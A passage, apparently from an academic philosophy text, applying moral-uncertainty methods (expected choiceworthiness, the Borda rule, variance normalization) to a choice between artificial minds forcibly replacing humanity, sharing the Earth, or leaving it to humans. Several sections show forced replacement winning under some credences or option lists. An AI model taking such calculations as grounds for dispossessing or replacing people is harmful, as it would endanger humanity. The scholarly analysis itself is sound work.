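The reversal is also harder to achieve for forced replacement. Doug's lie saves ten people who would otherwise die, while forced replacement gains almost nothing that sharing would not. Suppose the deaths and suffering it causes count as a loss of 5 points on the impartialist scale, and that impartialism and absolutism agree on how bad this wrong is. If we rescale so that the wrong counts as 1, the impartialist scores become 20 for forced replacement, 19.8 for the shared future and 2 for the human future. Forced replacement leads the human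 future by 18, so it beats the human future if the credence in this version of impartialism is more than an eighteenth of the credence in absolutism. But it leads the shared future by only 0.2, so to beat that option, the credence in this version of impartialism would have to be more than five times the credence in absolutism.

### A finite weight for the constraint

On a milder view, forced replacement is very wrong but not infinitely so. Suppose the rights view gives it a score of −*K*, where *K* is a number of points on the impartialist scale, and gives the other futures 0. The calculation has to leave out the special-obligations view, because that view only ranks the futures and doesn't score them. The averages below use a credence of 0.9 in impartialism and 0.1 in the rights view.

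| Option | Impartialism (0.9) | Rights view (0.1) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced replacement | 100 | −*K* | 90 − 0.1*K* |
| Voluntary replacement | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Shared future | 99 | 0 | 89.1 |
| Human future | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Forced replacement beats the shared future only if 90 − 0.1*K* is greater than 89.1, which means *K* is below 9. It beats the human future only if 90 − 0.1*K* is greater than 9, which means *K* is below 810.

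The same calculation works for other credences. Forced replacement beats an alternative only if *K* is less than replacement's lead over that alternative on the impartialist scale, multiplied by the odds in favour of impartialism, which are 9 to 1 here.

| Credence in the rights view | Beats the shared future if *K* is below | Beats voluntary replacement if *K* is below | Beats the human future if *K* is below |
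|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 90 | 810 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 990 | 8,910 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 9,990 | 89,910 |

A prohibition therefore doesn't need infinite weight to block forced replacement when a good compromise is available. Someone with a credence of 0.1 need only think that killing or dispossessing humanity is a tenth as bad as the 90-point loss that an impartialist sees in the human future. Without the compromise, they would have to think it more than nine times as bad as that loss. A worse compromise raises the weight required. If conflict between humans and artificial minds lowered the shared future's score from 99 to 60, *K* would have to be at least 360 to block forced replacement.

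### What could fix *K*

Someone who thinks enough value could justify force can set *K* by asking how much it would take. If the answer is a gain of 500 points, *K* is 500. The same method earlier gave a killing a weight of about 1,000 lives, and again it yields no number for absolutists.

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct *K*. In their view, each value of *K* belongs to a different moral theory, and we have to divide our credence among these theories as we would among any others, by considering cases and arguments. They think it also matters why someone came to doubt an earlier view.

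Suppose Sophie used to give her family's welfare extra weight and now finds it plausible that everyone counts equally. If the simplicity of the impartial view persuaded her, she should mostly suppose that her family matters only as much as she used to think strangers did. If she was struck by how arbitrary it is that these particular people are her family, she should mostly suppose that strangers matter as much as she used to think her family did, in which case more is at stake in helping strangers than in the first case.

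A similar question arises for people who begin with a belief in rights. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish a utilitarianism on which nobody has rights from one on which people have rights not to be killed and equally strong rights to be saved. Both rank all acts in the same way, but on the second, each preventable death is as serious as a killing is on the rights view. *K* should be smaller for someone who reaches impartialism through the second version, because more is at stake on the impartialist side. This kind of reasoning can show whether *K* should go up or down, but it rarely produces a figure.

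Others would fix *K* by a rule that gives every theory an equal say. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes giving each theory the same total number of points to distribute among the options. The impartialist scores for the four futures add up to 299. If the rights view divides 299 points equally among the three permissible futures and gives forced replacement none, *K* is about 99.7. Ted Lockhart's rule, which equalizes the gap between each theory's best and worst options, makes *K* 90. Equalizing the variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, makes it about 87. MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal variance for theories that have magnitudes but no common unit.

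With a credence of 0.1 in the rights view, all three rules rank the shared future first and the human future last. They differ only over whether forced or voluntary replacement comes second, because that order changes at *K* = 90.

This agreement offers limited reassurance because Leicht's rule depends on where the impartialist scale has its zero, which is arbitrary on an interval scale. Adding 1,000 to all four impartialist scores preserves the differences between them but raises *K* to 1,433, enough to put the human future ahead of forced replacement. Adding a constant does not affect the other two rules.

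Baker objects more broadly that equal say makes people ignore how much is at stake. Suppose someone is equally unsure between Peter Singer's demanding view of what the rich owe the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. This person should surely spend more on charity than on bowling, but equal say gives the two views the same influence. Leicht thinks a fixed total of points can still reflect the stakes, because a theory's points can be concentrated on one option or spread out. But a believer in rights could complain that how wrong it is to forcibly replace humanity would then depend on how an impartialist scores the alternatives.

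### Swamping by very large futures

The impartialist scores of 10 to 100 are invented, and the real quantities could be far larger if artificial minds spread beyond the Earth and lasted for billions of years. Suppose all the impartialist scores are a million times higher. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, forced replacement then beats the shared future if *K* is below 9 million. Even someone with a credence of 0.001 in impartialism would have to favour forced replacement over the shared future if *K* were below about 1,000, and over the human future if *K* were below about 90,000. For any finite *K*, a large enough future would outweigh it.

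Makins calls this swamping. A theory swamps the others when the differences between options are so large on that theory that it determines the choice, even though the person thinks it very unlikely to be true. Makins distinguishes swamping, which makes the calculation's results hard to believe, from the problem of infinite values, which makes the calculation itself break down. Swamping comes from the same feature that makes the method attractive. People wear seatbelts even though they probably won't crash, because a crash would be so bad, and averaging across moral theories extends this caution to unlikely ones.

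Baker notes that many people who think the far future should often guide present choices make an exception where important constraints apply. Forced replacement would clearly fall under this exception. But someone who averages across moral views cannot simply adopt it, because it rests on a moral view about constraints and counts only in proportion to their credence in that view.

Swamping can also work in humanity's favour. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.099 in a rights view on which *K* is 5 and 0.001 in another on which it is a billion. The first view lowers the average for forced replacement by about half a point and the second by a million points. Unless the impartialist stakes are just as large, forced replacement loses, and the prohibition is almost a veto even though its weight is finite. Someone unsure about *K* can thus end up deciding by the largest value of *K* they take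 at all seriously.

Baker argues that nobody can dismiss such inflated theories as known to be false, because almost anything that counts against an inflated theory counts equally against its ordinary version. By contrast, when a stranger promises astronomical benefits in return for someone's wallet, there are ordinary reasons to think the stranger is lying.

A common response is to cap how much choiceworthiness can matter, so that each additional point counts for less and the total never exceeds, say, 100. With impartialist scores a million times higher, forced replacement and the shared future would both be practically at the cap, and any noticeable *K* would rule out force. But the human future would be practically at the cap too, although it contains only a tenth as much value as forced replacement. Baker illustrates this fault more generally with someone who has a credence of 0.49 in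 a theory on which 100,000 points are at stake and 0.51 in an opposing theory on which 10,000 are. A cap of 100 makes the two stakes look equal, so the person follows the theory with slightly more credence and much less at stake.

A milder form of risk aversion, which only shrinks small probabilities, can't stop swamping, because large enough stakes make up for any probability above zero. People may also be unsure whether to be risk-averse about morality at all. Baker suspects that swamping would then return when they weigh risk aversion against plain averaging, since the stakes are so much greater if plain averaging is correct.

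Makins suggests asking how much a person would want each option if a given theory were true. This would also prevent most swamping. Someone could suppose that aggregative impartialism is true and agree that a million times more happiness is a million times better, but still not want it a million times as much. Their desires would also give a value for *K*, because they could compare how strongly they would want to avoid forced replacement if the rights view were true with how strongly they would want the benefits of replacement if impartialism were true. Swamping would remain only for people whose desires were that extreme, and Makins considers it unobjectionable in their case.

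The proposal fits a private choice, such as what to do with lottery winnings, better than a choice made for all of humanity. A decision-maker who would not much mind violating people's rights, even supposing they had them, would get a small *K* and might go ahead. Makins accepts that such a person could be criticized as immoral, though not as irrational, but this criticism would do little to help the people they dispossess.

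### Whether a finite weight is still a prohibition

Tarsney charges that people who give constraints finite weights give up what is distinctive of deontology. If *K* is 810, the wrong of forced replacement becomes one consideration among others, and a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Impartialists reason this way, but believers in rights usually think that benefits to others are the wrong kind of thing to justify killing someone.

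Lazar defends using numbers to compare outcomes. He argues that this doesn't commit anyone to thinking that moral reasons behave like numbers in other ways, such as by simply adding up. The description of an outcome includes the act that brought it about, so a world in which someone killed to get resources can score lower than one with the same welfare in which nobody did. A finite weight can also express his view that duties not to harm are more demanding than duties to aid.

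Lazar's defence works for milder views of rights, which already allow that enough lives can outweigh a constraint, but Tarsney's charge succeeds against anyone who offers a finite *K* as a translation of absolutism. Even milder views may resist swamping, because Lazar's account of deontology also includes scepticism about imposing large costs on a few people for benefits that are small for each recipient and large only in total. This scepticism would apply if the gain came from very slightly improving the lives of minds that would exist anyway, but not directly to forced replacement in which each artificial mind would gain a whole happy life. A single *K* for forced replacement cannot distinguish these two cases.

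A fixed score of 0 for every permissible option also misrepresents the rights view. That view permits humans to share the Earth's resources or keep them, but the shared future has a higher average than the human future whatever *K* is, because both score 0 on the rights view and only their impartialist scores differ. Someone 99.9% sure that people may keep what they own would still have to support giving up 99% of it. MacAskill and colleagues answer a similar objection about donating to charity by pointing out that people also have reasons to benefit themselves and their families. Adding such reasons would raise the human future's score on the rights view, but at a credence of 0.1 it would need a lead of more than 801 points on that view to have the higher average.

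Kaczmarek and Lloyd argue that one number per option cannot capture this freedom. They distinguish the strength of the reasons that *require* an act from the strength of those that *justify* it, and count an act as permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative. Suppose you could stop a trolley from killing five people by putting your legs in its path. Rescuing them might have a requiring strength of 5, while refusing has a requiring strength of only 0.5 but a justifying strength of 10, because your body is yours. You may therefore refuse, but you don't have to. Humanity's claim to its own resources could work the same way, justifying people in keeping them without making it wrong to share.

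Ibo van de Poel (2025) raises a further difficulty for public decisions in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*. His example uses made-up numbers to score pandemic lockdown options on utilitarian, social-justice and libertarian views. A full lockdown wins with an average of 31, against 26 for a partial lockdown and 26 for none. Citizens who asked why they had to stay at home would be told that a calculation across three theories had produced this result, which is not a moral reason that anyone holding one of those theories would recognize. Van de Poel thinks governments owe people a justification in terms of reasons, and should look for a coherent overall position instead of applying a formula. Such a justification is even more important for forced replacement, where at a credence of 0.1 the difference between a *K* of 8 and a *K* of 10 could decide whether people lost their homes.

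Ross has since proposed a view that keeps expected values but leaves people more freedom. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, suggest that an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to some permissible set of preferences. If a morally uncertain person is permitted to prefer that humanity keep the Earth, choosing the human future could be permissible even though the shared future has the higher expected choiceworthiness. Whether forced replacement is permissible would then depend on whether anyone is permitted to have preferences that favour it.

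## Ranking options without magnitudes: the Borda rule

The expected choiceworthiness calculations left out the special-obligations view because it only ranks the four futures. They included the rights view only by adding a number, *K*, that the view does not contain. Election ballots can similarly show that a voter prefers one candidate to another without showing how strongly, and voting theorists have long studied how to combine such ballots. MacAskill and colleagues borrow a rule from voting theory for people whose moral theories only rank options.

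### Theories as voters

In the voting analogy, each moral theory is a voter, its ranking of the options is its ballot, and the decision-maker's credence in the theory is the weight of its vote.

The analogy between moral theories and voters is imperfect, partly in the rule's favour. Voting theorists often reject the Borda rule because it strongly rewards voters who misreport their preferences. This objection doesn't carry over to moral theories, because a decision-maker who misdescribed a theory's ranking would deceive only herself. However, a voting rule for theories needs some justification other than fairness to the voters, since theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly.

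MacAskill and colleagues introduce the rule with the example of Julia, a judge who is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent of murder. If she acquits him, a crowd outside that wants a conviction will riot, and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, a later court will acquit him, and a riot will be much less likely. Julia has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal last. She has 34% credence in a common-sense view that ranks a retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last, and 31% in a deontological theory that ranks acquittal first, a retrial second and conviction last.

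Under the Borda rule, an option's score on a theory is the number of options below it in the theory's ranking minus the number above it. Tied options count toward neither number. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds up the results. She chooses the option with the highest total. When no theory has ties, as here, counting only the options below each one gives the same order.

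| Verdict | Utilitarianism (35%) | Common sense (34%) | Deontology (31%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Retrial | 1 | 2 | 1 | 134 |
| Innocent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 |

The retrial wins easily. If Julia instead followed the theory she finds most likely, she would convict an innocent man because of a one-point difference in credence, even though she is certain that the retrial is at least second best.

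### Why not compare options two at a time?

Many voting theorists prefer Condorcet methods, which compare the options in pairs. If one option beats every other, it is called the Condorcet winner, and these methods always choose it. In Julia's case the Condorcet winner is again the retrial, which beats conviction by 65% to 35% and acquittal by 69% to 31%.

Sometimes no option wins every comparison. Jason, a manager in another of the book's cases, must choose whether to hire a single mother with no other prospects, a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, or a young Black man from a poor background who has other offers. He has 30% credence in a virtue theory, which ranks them in that order. He has 30% credence in hiring by qualifications, which ranks the graduate first, the young man second and the mother last. He has 40% credence in maximizing the benefit to society, which ranks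 the young man first, the mother second and the graduate last. Weighted by credence, the mother beats the graduate by 70 to 30, the graduate beats the young man by 60 to 40, and the young man beats the mother by 70 to 30.

Condorcet methods need a further rule for such cycles. The Simpson–Kramer method chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which is the young man. The Borda rule also chooses him, with simple scores of 110 for him, 100 for the mother and 90 for the graduate.

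MacAskill and colleagues reject Condorcet methods because these methods violate a principle called Updating Consistency. Suppose option A ranks above option B overall, and a particular theory also ranks A above B. Under this principle, raising one's credence in that theory, while lowering credence in all the others proportionally, should not reverse the overall ranking. It would be perverse if new evidence for a theory led someone to switch to an option that the theory ranks lower.

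Their counterexample involves Jane, a military commander who must take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb an ammunition factory, go moderately armed or go heavily armed. She divides her credence among five theories, with only 1/16 in the strictest. That theory ranks going moderately armed first, followed by going heavily armed, bombing the factory and bombing the hospital. Jane then hears new arguments for this theory and raises her credence in it to 5/20. The table shows each option's worst defeat, measured as the credence against it minus the credence for it.

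| Option | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb the hospital | 6/16 | 10/20 |
| Bomb the factory | 6/16 | 2/20 |
| Go moderately armed | 8/16 | 4/20 |
| Go heavily armed | 4/16 | 8/20 |

The Simpson–Kramer method first recommends that Jane go heavily armed. After she becomes more confident in the strict theory, which ranks going heavily armed above bombing the factory, the method recommends bombing the factory. The voting theorist Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet method has this fault in some cases. Under the Borda rule, the recommendation changes in the right direction, from bombing the hospital, which the strict theory ranks last, to going heavily armed, which it ranks second.

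An example shows why the Borda rule satisfies the principle. Suppose that sharing has a higher total than robbing, and that someone moves a tenth of the way towards certainty in a theory that also ranks sharing higher. Each option's new total is nine-tenths of its old total plus a tenth of its score on that theory. Both parts are larger for sharing, so its new total is still higher than robbing's.

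The same argument works for any scoring rule, meaning any rule that gives a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking, such as 10 for first, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last. To single out the Borda rule, MacAskill and colleagues add a second principle, Cancellation. Under this principle, all the options should tie if, for every pair, someone thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one. The mathematician H. P. Young proved that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies Cancellation.

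Cancellation has a controversial implication. Suppose voluntary replacement is unavailable, and someone divides their credence equally between aggregative impartialism and the special-obligations view. Impartialism ranks forced replacement first, the shared future second and the human future last, and the special-obligations view ranks them in the opposite order. By Cancellation, all three tie, so this person may choose forced replacement. Many people would think sharing is obviously the right compromise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that favouring the middle option is the equivalent of risk aversion for rankings, and that risk neutrality should be the default here, as it is for expected choiceworthiness. But a believer in constraints who rejected that default for expected choiceworthiness has no reason to accept it for rankings.

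Adding voluntary replacement to the list breaks the tie. Both theories rank it just below the shared future, so the shared future gains a point under each and wins. But nobody in this position would choose voluntary replacement, so its availability seems a poor reason to prefer the shared future.

### Scoring the four futures

The Borda rule gives the following scores for someone with credences of 0.60 in impartialism, 0.25 in the rights view and 0.15 in the special-obligations view. The rights view ranks the three permissible futures equally and above forced replacement, so each gets one point under that view.

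| Option | Impartialism (0.60) | Rights view (0.25) | Special obligations (0.15) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced replacement | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0.6 |
| Shared future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Voluntary replacement | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Human future | −3 | 1 | 3 | −1.1 |

The shared future wins under the Borda rule. A Condorcet method would choose forced replacement, which beats each of the other options by 0.60 to 0.40. Whenever a theory has more than half of someone's credence, its favourite option wins every pairwise comparison. For this person, whether humanity loses everything depends on which kind of voting rule is better, so the argument from Updating Consistency matters a great deal.

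Under the Borda rule, forced replacement needs more than a bare majority of credence in impartialism to win. If *p* is the credence in impartialism, forced replacement's total is 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3. The shared future scores 1 on all three theories, so its total is always 1. Forced replacement wins only if 6*p* − 3 is greater than 1, so *p* must be above 2/3. This threshold doesn't depend on how the remaining credence is divided between the rights view and special obligations.

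### How the list of options changes the result

The threshold of 2/3 depends on there being exactly one forbidden future and three permissible ones. Suppose there are *m* permissible futures instead, all ranked by impartialism below forced replacement. For simplicity, all credence outside impartialism goes to the rights view. On impartialism, forced replacement scores *m* and the best permissible future scores *m* − 2, a lead of 2 however long the list is. On the rights view, forced replacement scores −*m* and every permissible future scores 1, so forced replacement is behind by *m* + 1. It therefore wins only if

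2*p* > (*m* + 1)(1 − *p*), or *p* > (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 3).

Now suppose there is only one permissible future, and *n* ways of forcing replacement, such as by plague, by war or by eviction. Impartialism ranks these variants in some order, all above the permissible future, while the rights view forbids them all equally. On impartialism, the best variant scores *n* and the permissible future scores −*n*, a lead of 2*n*. On the rights view, each variant scores −1 and the permissible future scores *n*, so the variant is behind by *n* + 1. The best variant wins if

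2*np* > (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*), or *p* > (*n* + 1)/(3*n* + 1).

| Number of futures (*m* or *n*) | Credence needed with *m* permissible futures and one forbidden | Credence needed with *n* forbidden variants and one permissible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

Listing more permissible futures therefore lowers the confidence in the rights view needed to rule out force, and listing more atrocities raises it. With a hundred forbidden variants, the Borda rule could require someone to use force even if they were 65% sure it was wrong. This distortion arises because impartialism ranks some options above others that the rights view treats alike. If impartialism ranked all the variants equally, the threshold would stay at one half.

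Removing options can also change the result. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in impartialism should choose the shared future when all four options are available. If voluntary replacement and the human future are removed, forced replacement beats the shared future by 0.6 to 0.4. This violates Contraction Consistency, the principle that removing options one would not have chosen should not affect which remaining option is best.

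MacAskill and colleagues admit the violation and are unsure how serious it is. They consider the worry that someone who violates the principle might make a series of trades that leaves them worse off than when they started, but cite recent work arguing that such people can avoid this. Another worry is that the violation encourages tactical voting, but theories cannot vote tactically. People can still manipulate the list of options. An adviser who wanted forced replacement could persuade the decision-maker in the last example by declaring the human future unrealistic and leaving voluntary replacement off the agenda.

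One way to avoid this is to score each option against every conceivable option. MacAskill and colleagues call this the broad version of the rule. They tentatively prefer the narrow version, which compares only the available options, because nobody could work out where an option such as forced replacement ranks among everything anyone might ever do.

### Giving options a size

The way people describe their options causes a similar problem. In an example that MacAskill and colleagues credit to Graham Oddie, Sophie can let a runaway train kill five people, flick a switch so that it kills one, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30% credence in a simple Kantian view that ranks doing nothing first and the other two equally, and 30% in a more sophisticated Kantian view that ranks doing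 nothing first, flicking second and pushing last. The weighted scores are 50 for flicking the switch, 40 for doing nothing and −90 for pushing.

Sophie then notices that she can flick the switch left or right, with the same effect. If these count as two options, each still scores 50, but doing nothing rises to 60 because the Kantian theories now rank it above one more option. Under the Borda rule, she should then do nothing and let five people die.

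The proposed repair is to use a measure, which gives every option a size so that the sizes add up to 1. An option's score is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If Sophie's three options each have a size of 1/3, flicking the switch wins. Splitting that option into two options of size 1/6 each doesn't change the result.

For the futures, a measure replaces the number of options with the share of the possibilities they occupy. Let *a* be the total share of futures in which replacement is forced, and suppose the best of these has the same share as the best permissible future. The best forced future then scores 2*a* higher on impartialism and 1 lower on the rights view, so it wins if *p* is above 1/(1 + 2*a*). This threshold falls from about 0.83 when forced futures occupy a tenth of the possibilities to about 0.36 when they occupy nine-tenths.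 At a credence of 0.6 in impartialism, the best forced future wins if forced futures occupy more than a third of the possibilities.

Even with a measure, dividing an option can change the result if a theory prefers some of the parts to others. If each of the four futures has size 1/4 and forced replacement is divided into many slightly different variants with the same total size, the threshold falls from 0.67 to about 0.57, because ranking above the other variants now raises the best variant's score. The measure still helps considerably, since without it the threshold would fall towards 0.33.

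The larger difficulty is deciding how to measure an option's size. Tarsney thinks it would be extremely hard to define a principled, general measure without reaching wildly implausible conclusions. If size depended on the number of physically different ways to carry out an option, a new weapon that could destroy humanity in a million ways would strengthen the case for destroying humanity. If size depended on moral differences, moral theories would also disagree about sizes, since a believer in rights might count all those ways as a single option. MacAskill and colleagues show that a measure would solve the problem of Sophie's switch, but they don't explain how to choose one.

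Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the Borda rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to near-copies of options and to options that are worse than an alternative for everyone. The rule gives equal weight to each of an option's rivals, whereas Nehring proposes weights that depend on the whole set of rankings. This looks more promising than a fixed measure, because the rankings can show that an option is a near-copy or that nobody has reason to choose it. Voluntary replacement, which no theory ranks above the shared future, could then get little weight.

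### Keeping the magnitudes that impartialism provides

Treating aggregative impartialism as only a ranking discards useful information. On that theory, forced replacement ranks one place above the shared future but leads by only one point out of a hundred, while the human future scores 80 points below even voluntary replacement. MacAskill and colleagues recommend keeping these magnitudes, converting only the ordinal theories into Borda scores, and then rescaling the scores so that every theory has the same variance.

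Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The impartialist scores of 100, 99, 90 and 10 have a mean of 74.75 and a standard deviation of about 37.6. The rights view's Borda scores of −3, 1, 1 and 1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.73. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives both theories a variance of 1.

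| Option | Impartialism, rescaled | Rights view, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Forced replacement | 0.67 | −1.73 |
| Shared future | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Voluntary replacement | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Human future | −1.72 | 0.58 |

Forced replacement now leads the shared future by only 0.0266 on impartialism and trails it by 2.31 on the rights view. It wins if 0.0266*p* is greater than 2.31(1 − *p*), which requires a credence in impartialism above about 0.989, compared with 2/3 under plain Borda scores.

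Part of the increase comes from ties in the rights view, which make its Borda scores less spread out than those of a complete ranking. Equalizing the variance compensates by giving the prohibition more weight. If impartialism also only ranked the options, this alone would raise the threshold to about 0.72. The rest comes from the magnitudes, since an impartialist gives up almost nothing by sharing. The threshold also rises sharply against voluntary replacement, but much less against the human future, which an impartialist considers far worse than forced replacement.

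| Forced replacement beats | Credence needed with plain Borda scores | Credence needed with equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Shared future | 0.667 | 0.989 |
| Voluntary replacement | 0.500 | 0.897 |
| Human future | 0.400 | 0.491 |

With credences of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 in the three theories, the rescaled totals are 0.60 for the shared future, 0.32 for voluntary replacement, −0.23 for forced replacement and −0.69 for the human future. Forced replacement drops from second place to third.

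MacAskill and colleagues argue that equalizing variance is the best way to give equal influence to theories that share no common unit. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. If we plot the scores as a point in space, with one dimension per option, the distance from the nearest uniform theory is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with equal influence have equal variance. They reach the same result from voting power, by requiring that a tiny increase in credence in any theory produce the same expected gain by that theory's own standards.

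They also argue that equal variance is fairer than Lockhart's rule, which equalizes the gap between the best and worst options. Suppose someone has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which all acts are either permissible or about equally wrong, and 99% credence in a utilitarian theory on which the worst possible act would force 10 billion people to live in agony. If Lockhart's rule covers all conceivable acts, one lie becomes as bad on absolutism as those 10 billion lives of agony are on utilitarianism. The person would then be forbidden to lie to a murderer to save their family, even if their credence in absolutism were far below 1%. Equal variance reduces this effect because the absolutist theory puts most acts at one extreme or the other, while the utilitarian theory puts most acts near the middle.

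### Irrelevant options and equal variance

Tarsney objects that equal variance can also give a theory far too much influence. Suppose someone has a million options and ten theories that only rank them, and all ten agree on which hundred options are worth considering. Nine of the theories also rank the 999,900 bad options in detail, while the tenth treats them all as equally bad. This difference is irrelevant to choosing among the good options, but it makes the tenth theory's scores much less spread out, so the rescaling magnifies all its other distinctions.

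The standard deviation of the Borda scores is about 577,000 for each of the nine theories and about 10,000 for the tenth, so each place in the tenth theory's ranking of the good options counts about 58 times as much as a place in one of the others. With a credence of only 1%, the tenth theory has more than half as much influence as the other nine combined. These figures do not support Tarsney's stronger claim that the tenth theory's favourite option is guaranteed to win, since the other nine could outvote it if they agreed. Still, a theory should not gain any influence from being indifferent among hopeless options.

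A second version of the objection applies to theories with magnitudes. In this case, one of ten options is terrible on all ten theories, but about a billion times worse on five of them than on the other five. Giving every theory equal variance shrinks the differences between the remaining options on the five more extreme theories, so those theories barely affect which reasonable option is chosen.

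The human future has this effect in the example, where its low score on impartialism is the main reason the one-point gap between forced replacement and the shared future becomes so small. Without the human future on the list, the threshold would fall from 0.989 to about 0.905. If it scored −900 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 0.999. The worse an impartialist thinks it would be to leave everything to humans, the more strongly the method favours the shared future over forced replacement. It is hard to see why it should, since the human future is not one of the two options being compared.

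Tarsney also shows that the method violates Updating Consistency, the principle that MacAskill and colleagues used against Condorcet methods. Suppose three options score 1, 0 and minus a billion on a theory with a credence of 0.3, and 1, 0 and 0 on a second theory with a credence of 0.4. On a third theory, with a credence of 0.3, they score 0, 1 and 0. The first two theories share a unit, so we must rescale them together, but the third has no common unit with them. Because of the score of minus a billion, rescaling shrinks the first option's advantage over the second on the first two theories almost to nothing, and the second option wins. If the person then abandons the first theory and raises the other credences in proportion, to 4/7 and 3/7, the first option wins, even though the abandoned theory favoured it.

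This weakens the case for Borda over Condorcet. The argument still works when every theory only ranks the options, but almost nobody is in that position, and someone torn between total utilitarianism and a belief in rights certainly isn't. Tarsney suspects that no plausible method fully satisfies Updating Consistency, and prefers to combine theories in stages.

### Whether the rule invents magnitudes

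Tarsney's more basic complaint is that turning a ranking into numbers means "making things up". Many sets of numbers fit the same ranking, and the Borda rule uses equally spaced ones. On the special-obligations view, the step from the human future to the shared future therefore counts as much as the step from voluntary to forced replacement. But someone loyal to humanity would not agree that giving up most of the Earth by consent is as large a loss as dying by violence instead of dying out peacefully.

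Equal spacing would be a sensible guess if the theory had magnitudes that the decision-maker didn't know, but a theory without magnitudes has no spacing to guess. Tarsney therefore thinks that the Borda rule's sensitivity to other options makes sense only if its scores are rough evidence of hidden magnitudes. If a theory has magnitudes, an option it ranks fifty places above another is probably much better, but without magnitudes the gap means only that there are many options in between.

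MacAskill and colleagues reply that the scores are only a way to reach a decision, not a measure of choiceworthiness, much as a football league awards three points for a win without implying that a win is three times as good as a draw. The rule can also do without scores for individual theories. An option's total is the credence that it is better than a rival minus the credence that it is worse, summed over all its rivals. Forced replacement beats each of its three rivals by 0.60 to 0.40, which gives 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, as before. The shared future is 0.2 behind forced replacement, 0.75 ahead of voluntary replacement and 0.45 ahead of the human future, which gives 1.0.

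This calculation uses only rankings and credences, which answers the objection that the rule requires inventing a strength of preference for each theory. But it still adds the comparisons together, so a 0.2 lead over one rival option offsets a 0.2 deficit against another. That trade-off needs a justification that the theories don't provide.

Tarsney accepts that the charge of arbitrariness is hard to prove, because the Borda rule has more to recommend it than other scoring rules. For example, it never chooses an option that loses every pairwise comparison, and never ranks last an option that wins them all. Maskin offers another defence in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. The economist Kenneth Arrow required that society's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Maskin argues that this condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule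 from responding to how intensely people prefer one option to another. Only the Borda rule satisfies both a weaker condition that allows for intensity and several standard conditions.

This is a good argument for using the rule in elections, because voters do have stronger and weaker preferences, but it is a weaker argument for using it with moral theories. *Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring 2023) lists moral uncertainty among the problems in which the rankings may be "intrinsically ordinal", meaning that no intensities underlie them. Maskin's reason for relaxing Arrow's condition does not apply to theories with such rankings. The argument works better for the special-obligations view, if its supporters have vague but real opinions about how much worse each future is, than for a rights view that only forbids acts.

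### Whether the rights view gets a veto

The Borda rule does not give the rights view a veto. On the rights view, forced replacement scores −3 whether the prohibition is mild or absolute, because even an infinitely bad option can rank no lower than last. At a credence of one in a million, the prohibition makes almost no difference to the totals, and forced replacement has the highest total. The same limit stops a ban on white lies from determining everything a person does. It also stops the size of the future from outweighing the prohibition, since multiplying every impartialist score by a million changes neither the ranking nor the rescaled scores.

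An absolutist will find this unsatisfactory. If two views prohibit forced replacement and permit everything else, they have exactly the same influence, even if forced replacement is the worst crime imaginable on one view and only slightly improper on the other. MacAskill and colleagues can reply that when a theory provides no magnitudes, the method weighs credence rather than severity. But many people who believe in rights think that severity is clear enough even without a number.

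The Borda rule gives the prohibition a share of the vote, and whether that share is enough to block forced replacement depends on the other options. In the four futures, a credence of 1/3 outside impartialism is enough with plain Borda scores, and just over 1% in the rights view is enough with equal variance. With about 200 permissible futures, a credence of 1% is enough even with plain Borda scores, and any credence above zero is enough if there are sufficiently many permissible futures. But if forced replacement and the human future are the only options, both methods become a majority vote, so someone with a credence of 0.51 in impartialism should choose forced replacement.

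## Prohibitions that apply above a threshold of probability

Under the Borda rule, whether the rights view can block forced replacement depends on which other options are available. Many people who believe in constraints would prefer a rule about the act itself. On a threshold view, an act is forbidden if its probability of violating a constraint is above a certain level, however much good it would do. Even people who are certain that constraints exist need a rule for risky acts, because they rarely know whether an act will violate a constraint.

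### Forbidding every risk or only certain violations

An absolutist who forbids any act with the slightest chance of violating a constraint would have to forbid almost every act. Lee-Stronach calls this the Paralysis Problem in *Morality, Uncertainty*. Huemer points out that anything a person does might break a promise they made long ago and forgot.

The opposite policy forbids only acts that are certain to violate a constraint. Since people are almost never completely certain of anything, this prohibition would hardly ever apply. Someone who was 99.9% sure that a family was asleep in a house would be allowed to demolish it if the benefits were large enough.

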